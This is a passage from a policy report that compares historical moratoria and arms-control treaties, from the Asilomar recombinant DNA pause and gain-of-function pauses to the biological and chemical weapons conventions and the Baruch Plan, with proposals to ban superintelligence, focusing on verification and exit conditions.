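Two projects have weakened the case for a speed limit. One is NASA's experimental X-59, whose long, thin shape keeps its shock waves from merging, so people below hear only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). NASA plans to use the aircraft to study how communities respond to the sound, which could show how much noise people will accept.

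On 10 February 2025, the American company Boom Supersonic used Mach cutoff to fly a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. It flew under one of the FAA's test permits. The company's founder, Blake Scholl, campaigned for repeal. Boom had a commercial interest in repeal, but it also had evidence that the rule was forbidding harmless flights.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises government documents. A president usually cannot cancel a regulation by order alone, because the agency has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. The FAA met manufacturers and trade associations eight times in August 2025 but did not sign its proposal until 30 June 2026, almost seven months after the deadline. Comments closed on 17 August 2026, according to Knobbe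 Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026).

The 1973 ban still applies because the FAA has not issued a final rule. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, reports that the agency has until mid-2027 to finalise its noise standards. Those include the take-off and landing limits it must set before it can certify a new supersonic airliner. Congress is also considering the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). A statute would be harder to reverse than an FAA rule.

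Under the proposal, airlines could fly faster than sound over land if the overpressure at the ground never exceeded 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the average in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. The FAA chose this figure because measurements below it showed only a low rumble, comparable to background street noise. It acknowledges that it still lacks the data to set a tolerable level of boom, as it did in 1973. Aerospace America notes that the limit measures pressure, not decibels or annoyance. The FAA would therefore be replacing one proxy for annoyance with a closer one, which could still exclude aircraft like the X-59 if their thump exceeded 0.11 psf but bothered nobody.

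The new limit would be harder to enforce. At present, a single speed reading is enough to show a violation. Under the proposal, Mach 1.1 might be legal on a route one day and illegal the next, because Mach cutoff depends on temperature and wind. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports that the first operators would rely on Mach cutoff. They would have to predict the weather along the route, calculate the highest permissible speed and stay below it. The FAA would approve their methods in advance, but not each flight.

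A ban on a proxy for a harm is simple to enforce at first, but it becomes harder to defend once engineers can separate the proxy from the harm. To reduce this risk, the executive order requires the final noise rule to provide for periodic review as aircraft become quieter. Limits on training compute carry a similar risk.

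## Scientists' moratoria on genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of the most promising experiments in their field. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied, and most of the work resumed after a conference seven months later. Biologists have found it much harder to agree about experiments that make viruses and bacteria more dangerous. The US government has twice suspended such experiments and now refuses to fund them. Since December 2024 researchers have tried to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Nobody has made such an organism, so this effort is the closest current parallel to banning superintelligence before it exists.

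### The Berg letter

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA from one species and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually put it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. One team had already put frog DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public.

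The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a committee on the problem. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, the committee asked only for careful thought.

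The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to prepare guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. Full compliance is still plausible. Few groups had mastered the technique, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of it and had much to lose by waiting. Most American laboratories in the field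 depended on NIH money. Competitors stopped at the same time, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the halt. No investors were pressing scientists to continue, because there were no products yet.

### Four levels of containment

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

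| Risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, and most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
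| High | Work that might produce an organism capable of severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, bacteria rigorously tested for their inability to spread |

In the most original part of the plan, biologists would breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that any that escaped would die even if the other precautions failed.

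Neither condition in the 1974 letter had strictly been met. Berg and colleagues admitted that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult", and they expected safer bacteria only "in the near future". The participants partly lifted the halt anyway, although work with animal viruses generally had to wait for the safer bacteria. They kept some experiments off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

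### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

In June 1976 NIH turned this plan into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, called P1 to P4, and a list of prohibited experiments. Institutions had to follow the guidelines as a condition of NIH funding, and they still do, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026). Companies that took no federal money could ignore them.

That summer Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council voted to halt P3 and P4 work for three months and later extended the halt. It also appointed a review board of residents, most without scientific training, including a structural engineer and a nun. Scientists had feared that the public would shut their laboratories down, but after months of hearing evidence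 the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council enacted these rules in February 1977 and applied them to private companies as well.

NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. New evidence supported this. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in the human gut, and tests in 1979 found that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. Money mattered too, because companies were by then using bacteria to make human insulin. NIH is now replacing the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering biohazards in general, including natural pathogens, with less paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October.

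### Did scientists act to avoid a law?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. This left mainly questions of laboratory safety, which biologists could claim to be best qualified to answer. Critics concluded that the scientists wanted to regulate themselves before legislators did.

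The view that the biologists wanted to keep Congress out of the laboratory explains their later conduct better than it explains their original letter. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones, and none became law. But when the biologists wrote the letter in 1974, few politicians had heard of the subject, and they could have kept quiet. They may have wanted both to prevent an accident and to avoid regulation by Congress. Kennedy's objection to the procedure holds whatever their motives, because people living near the laboratories would have shared the risk but had no vote at Asilomar.

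### Pausing research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The controversial ones make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such work, but the halt lasted a year.

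After several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding some of this research in October 2014. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. NIH initially halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. In December 2017, NIH began funding such work again, subject to review by a government panel, which considered only a handful of projects over the following years.

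The Asilomar solution was of little use here. In 1974 the danger was a side effect, which biologists could reduce by using weakened bacteria, but a researcher studying whether a flu virus could evolve to spread between mammals needs a virus that can do so. The halt also lasted much longer, and the two sides disagreed about whether the experiments were worth doing.

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further. It stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and suspended potentially dangerous work at least until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. In notices that May and June, NIH told researchers how it would carry out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as critics point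 out in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

The U.S. government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which species it can infect, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct pathogen. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban has no set condition for ending, though officials must review the policy at least every four years. If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, a new independent board must examine it first. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

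Even with the policy published, the 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review system exists. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, a deadline that passed on 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. This leaves researchers with suspended projects, such as those on tuberculosis, with no clear date to plan around.

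Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. His complaint seems fair, because the policy depends on predicting "significant negative societal consequences" before an experiment. The American Society for Microbiology (now called ASM) objects to the prohibition itself. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities and training, because a ban could block work on detecting and treating disease. The policy covers privately funded research only if the institution also takes federal life sciences money, and even then it mainly requires reporting. The government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a statute.

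### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with everything else in the cell. It could not evolve naturally, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

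In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (38 scientists in all) warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria constantly leak into the body through small injuries and the gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to recognise mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them either. They would find enough to eat, because *E. coli* and many other bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. A mirror bacterium could therefore spread like an invasive species, and no one could distribute antibiotics to an entire ecosystem.

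Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution might remove that safeguard, or another biologist could remove it deliberately. Adamala and colleagues find few benefits to weigh against these risks. Mirror molecules may work as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. The group therefore wants research on the molecules to continue, but wants governments and funders to block any project that aims to create mirror bacteria. It also wants to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

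David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. His point about antibiotics is the weaker one, because they would protect patients but not forests or wild animals. His point about immunity is more serious, and *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) also reports that the evidence for immune evasion is uncertain. But even a substantial chance that Perrin is right would not justify building a mirror organism, because it offers so little in return.

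### What has happened since the warning

Some of the scientists who warned against mirror life gave up their own plans to create it. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she helped write the warning, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build them. Two of the scientists who wrote the warning said in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at building them had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a call not to create mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar that February, fifty years after the first conference. A UNESCO bioethics committee then recommended a worldwide moratorium.

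Ireland reports that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium on mirror-life research by February 2026. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Huxiu notes that no government has passed a law against such research. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) confirms that mirror life does not yet exist and suggests that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years.

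The restraint is encouraging, but scientists have given up little so far. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 2025, and no company was counting on selling one. Decisions are harder for useful research that also brings a mirror bacterium closer. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror drugs easier to produce but also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Some scientists treat it as a red line, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), while others want to use it outside cells.

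Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit on research should be set earlier than the last step before disaster, where even a small overstep would be dangerous. Leon Kass and his allies lost votes in the cloning debate because they drew the line early, and a ban on mirror ribosomes could divide biologists who now agree.

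### Exit conditions that somebody can meet

The conditions in the Berg letter were hardly more precise than those in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, since "better evaluated" could mean almost anything. But the letter called for a meeting at which the scientists involved could decide whether they had done enough, and satisfying one condition was sufficient, whereas the Statement requires both scientific consensus and public support. The 2015 summit on embryo editing also set two conditions without saying who would judge them, and nobody has declared them met.

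The 2014 funding pause had a more specific condition for ending. The government had to adopt a policy, and anyone could check whether it had. Meeting this condition showed that officials had finished a review, but the experiments were no safer. The 2025 suspension has a similar condition, but the government that must meet it can also extend the suspension. It did so in July, when completing the policy turned out not to be enough to lift the suspension.

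For mirror life, Adamala and colleagues would keep the prohibition "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This condition addresses the danger directly, but they don't specify who would judge the evidence or how much would be enough. Biologists can safely begin to gather evidence by studying mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Ireland describes grants from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for experiments on whether immune systems detect these molecules. Even good results would not establish how a whole bacterium would behave in every species it might infect. Researchers who wanted to show that superintelligence was safe would have a similar problem, because they could test only weaker systems and would have to guess how far the results applied to superintelligence.

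## The treaties against biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids its members to make or keep germs for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production". That already prohibits members from building a mirror bacterium as a weapon. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous germ weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, does have inspectors, who have confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons, but Syria still cheated on it.

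### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme without asking for anything in return. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A few months later he also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson with persuading him to do so.

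That July, Britain had proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the convention, the United States sided with Britain because many armies kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, but only if it had no provisions for verification. Britain and the United States dropped those provisions to keep Soviet support.

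The concession seemed minor because the United States had already renounced the weapons and could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Inspection would have been difficult too, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

The treaty therefore defines the offence by purpose. Members may keep germs only of types and in quantities that they can justify for peaceful uses, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that the criterion covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Better technology made the speed limit on supersonic aircraft obsolete, but it cannot do the same to this criterion. However, inspectors can measure speed or count chips more easily than they can establish what a laboratory intends to do with its bacteria.

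A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation, as could the other four permanent members.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s, using natural pathogens. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) finds that Soviet leaders decided to build a more advanced programme at about the time their diplomats were negotiating the treaty. Its scientists would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. Soviet biology had fallen behind Western biology, and some biologists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering to get the field established there.

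The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in 1973. Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine company with about forty facilities, whose staff split their time roughly equally between developing new weapons and cures. The real medical work helped explain why the company had its equipment. Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, says in his memoir *Biohazard* that the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and the Academy of Sciences also took part in the weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories.

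Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the United States ran a disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a secret germ weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, suggests that the campaign strengthened an existing Soviet suspicion. Inspections might have helped by letting the United States prove that it had stopped.

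In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but Meselson examined the Soviet account and for years considered it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been at the time of the release. In 1994 the team reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced that pattern. The cause of the deaths had remained in dispute for well over a decade, even though the leak killed dozens of people in a large city.

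Insiders exposed the programme's full extent. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop. According to Zilinskas, officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied that the programme was ever offensive, and Russia still keeps its military biology institutes closed to outsiders. A defector might also expose a secret AI project if people were still doing the research.

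### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russian officials toured plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer in 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits soon ended. UnHerd (2022) traces later American resistance to verification partly to industry's experience of these visits.

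Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* identifies the lack of a formal inspection system as the treaty's main gap. In 1995, members began negotiating a binding protocol to fill it. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defensive research.

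The first objection is partly right, because a laboratory can sterilise its tanks before a visitor arrives. But the worst known violation involved about fifty sites, and a network of that size is much harder to conceal from regular visitors than a single laboratory. The United States shared responsibility for the protocol's failure with other countries. Russia wanted the protocol to set threshold quantities of germs, which could have let a violator use the permitted amount as cover, and several developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for accepting inspections.

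The negotiators of the chemical treaty had prepared more thoroughly. In the late 1980s, governments held many practice inspections at chemical plants and military sites, then revised the draft rules based on what they learned. The exercise also brought their positions closer together. Governments could rehearse inspections of data centres in the same way before agreeing on any limit for AI.

### How the chemical inspectors work

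The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, employs the inspectors. Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| List | Examples | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A state may hold at most one tonne, for research, medicine or protection; no trade with non-members |
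| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Larger users declare their activities and accept inspections; no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | Larger producers declare their output and accept inspections; non-members that import it must certify its use |

In a routine inspection, the team compares a plant's declaration with its records and equipment, and may take samples. The trade rules give states a reason to join, because a country outside the treaty can't buy some chemicals that its industry may need.

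The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory at short notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the inspection. The accused state is allowed to cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, although several accused others of cheating, so the treaty's strongest power is untested. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing helps to clear the state it suspected, and it may face a demand in return.

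The routine system has worked well on weapons that states admitted to having. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons its members had declared. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*), together more than nine-tenths of the total. The United States was the last to finish, eleven years after its extended deadline (OPCW, 2024). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

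The treaty is not the only reason for this. In 1985, eight years before the United States signed, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons. To that extent, the United States promised to do what it already intended to do, as Downs and his colleagues would expect.

### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had removed them by the following June. But the inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and Syrian forces later used chlorine and, in 2017, sarin again. Chlorine is not on any of the three lists because countries need it to purify water, and only its use as a weapon is illegal.

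A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia ended the team's mandate in 2017 with its Security Council veto. The next year the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, voted to let the organization's own investigators identify who was responsible for attacks. The investigators attributed further attacks to the Syrian air force, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Western governments also imposed sanctions, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

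Syria did not fully cooperate until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad had never declared. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that the new government destroyed a first chemical missile in November. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that the OPCW had restored the country's rights in July. The inspectors had been right to doubt Assad's declaration, but they could not search a country at war for weapons its government was hiding.

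The penalty for breaking the rules depends heavily on who breaks them, as Russia's case shows. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. They survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died of Novichok poisoning. Britain identified the poison, and the OPCW confirmed the finding. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility, and more than twenty countries expelled about 150 Russian officials.

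The OPCW's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019 and voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023, but they have not suspended Russia's right to vote. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned seven scientists and two laboratories in July 2026 over the Salisbury poison and a chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024. No country threatened Russia with air strikes, and these penalties are light for a member accused of murder with a banned weapon.

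### Did states give up only weapons they did not need?

Sceptics think both bans were easy because the weapons were not very useful. The political scientist John Mueller has argued for decades that gas is a poor way to kill soldiers. By the State Department's figures, gas caused over 100,000 deaths in the First World War, only about one per cent of military deaths. The historian Bret Devereaux argued in 2020 that modern armies gave up gas because fast-moving troops with masks gain more from high explosives. He thinks gas still appeals to weaker armies that fight from fixed positions, such as Assad's.

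Richard Price gave the best-known reply in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that gas came to be seen as uniquely shameful partly because governments banned gas shells at a conference in The Hague in 1899, before any army had used them. Soldiers came to accept other new weapons that were just as cruel, but gas kept its stigma. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) emphasised the habits of armies instead. Britain and Germany held back from using gas in battle in the Second World War, even though Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked. Legro found that this was partly because their officers disliked gas and had not built it into their plans.

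Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. In the 1980s Iraq used it effectively against poorly protected Iranian infantry. Stigma did not prevent any of these attacks, and Iraq's success is hard to reconcile with the view that gas is useless.

The biological case is also awkward for the sceptics. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret American trials had shown germ weapons could kill on a massive scale. The Soviet leadership valued them enough to spend nearly two decades breaking the treaty. The review suggests that Nixon wanted poorer countries to think germ weapons were ineffective, so that they would not acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". If so, the United States gave up a useful weapon because the ban protected its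 lead in a better one, nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would require the leading countries to give up their own advantage.

The great powers were probably willing to sign because the weapons had limited use, but inspection seems to have mattered more for chemical weapons, which armies valued. The United States accepted a biological ban without verification, but insisted that states would need reliable assurance before they gave up chemical weapons. It agreed to a total chemical ban only when the treaty provided for inspectors. The Cold War had also ended by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a ban on superintelligence, which companies and governments value far more than gas, would need at least as much verification as the chemical treaty.

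### The current talks on the biological treaty

Members of the biological weapons treaty resumed discussing verification in 2022. According to the Arms Control Association (2024), one reason was Russia's accusation, also in 2022, that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons. Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it. Most governments did not believe the charge, but the treaty had no inspectors who could visit the Ukrainian laboratories and refute it.

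A working group has since drafted measures to strengthen the treaty. In February 2026, its members disagreed about what verification should cover. The United States wanted to limit it to the ban and the duty to destroy stocks, while some others wanted to include the treaty's promise to share biological technology for peaceful uses. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that a compromise in August settled most of this dispute, but not whether verification measures could be legally binding, which the United States had questioned. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that states are still divided over export controls, as they were in the 1990s.

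By the end of August the delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text. But the group works by consensus, and no paragraph binds any state until every state accepts the whole text. Russia and Iran have raised the most objections recently. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

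The final session is due to open on 7 December 2026 and run for five days. The draft asks a conference in 2027 to set up another working group to discuss how to verify compliance, so adopting it would not create an inspectorate. Dando and Whitby (2025) expect an effective system to need declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical treaty, and they think rapid progress is unlikely.

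## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan, test bans and the freeze movement

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the world accepted controls much stricter than any that biological weapons negotiators are now discussing. The Soviet Union refused. Governments later agreed to the narrower step of halting nuclear test explosions, and the last confirmed test was North Korea's in 2017. In the 1980s a huge American movement campaigned to freeze the whole nuclear arms race. It did not win a freeze, and historians still argue about whether it helped bring about the 1987 missile treaty.

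### The offer of 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen for his standing with Congress, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He had adapted it from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had finished in March 1946. The group thought inspectors could not reliably police national uranium plants, so it proposed that an international authority own and run all nuclear operations with a military use.

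International ownership of dangerous plants would have made violations easy to recognise. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that seeing anyone other than the international authority running such a plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal". The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives the example of an enrichment plant, which would have been illegal for any government to own. Inspectors would not have had to guess its purpose, as they must with a tank of bacteria.

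Baruch also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. As a safeguard, Oppenheimer's group had instead wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed.

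Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the two plans.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and other resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority runs them | Governments keep them |
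| Punishment | International penalties, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end, once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits while the United States went on making bombs. Disclosing Soviet atomic sites would also have given the United States a list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

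### Who was to blame

Some historians blame Baruch. Shane Maddock, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, considers the plan an "obvious propaganda ploy", designed for Moscow to reject. Baruch certainly made agreement harder by insisting that the great powers give up their veto on atomic matters. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out at the time that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which other states could start whatever the Security Council decided.

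Others think Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. He did so after a Soviet physicist warned that opposing all verification made the country's position look weak. But the same account doubts that he wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

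In 1974 the historian Barton Bernstein set out a third view, that neither government would take the risks the other required. Zaidi and Dafoe come close to this when they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough. By the middle of 1946 American officials had also lost hope and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The evidence on Stalin suggests that a more generous American offer would probably have failed too, though he would have found it harder to reject.

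The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless, and OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

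The Sanders and Casar bill would reverse the sequence in the Baruch Plan by requiring American companies to stop work on advanced AI before any rival agreed to anything. That would address Wallace's complaint, but the United States would give up much of what it could offer in return for inspections.

### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

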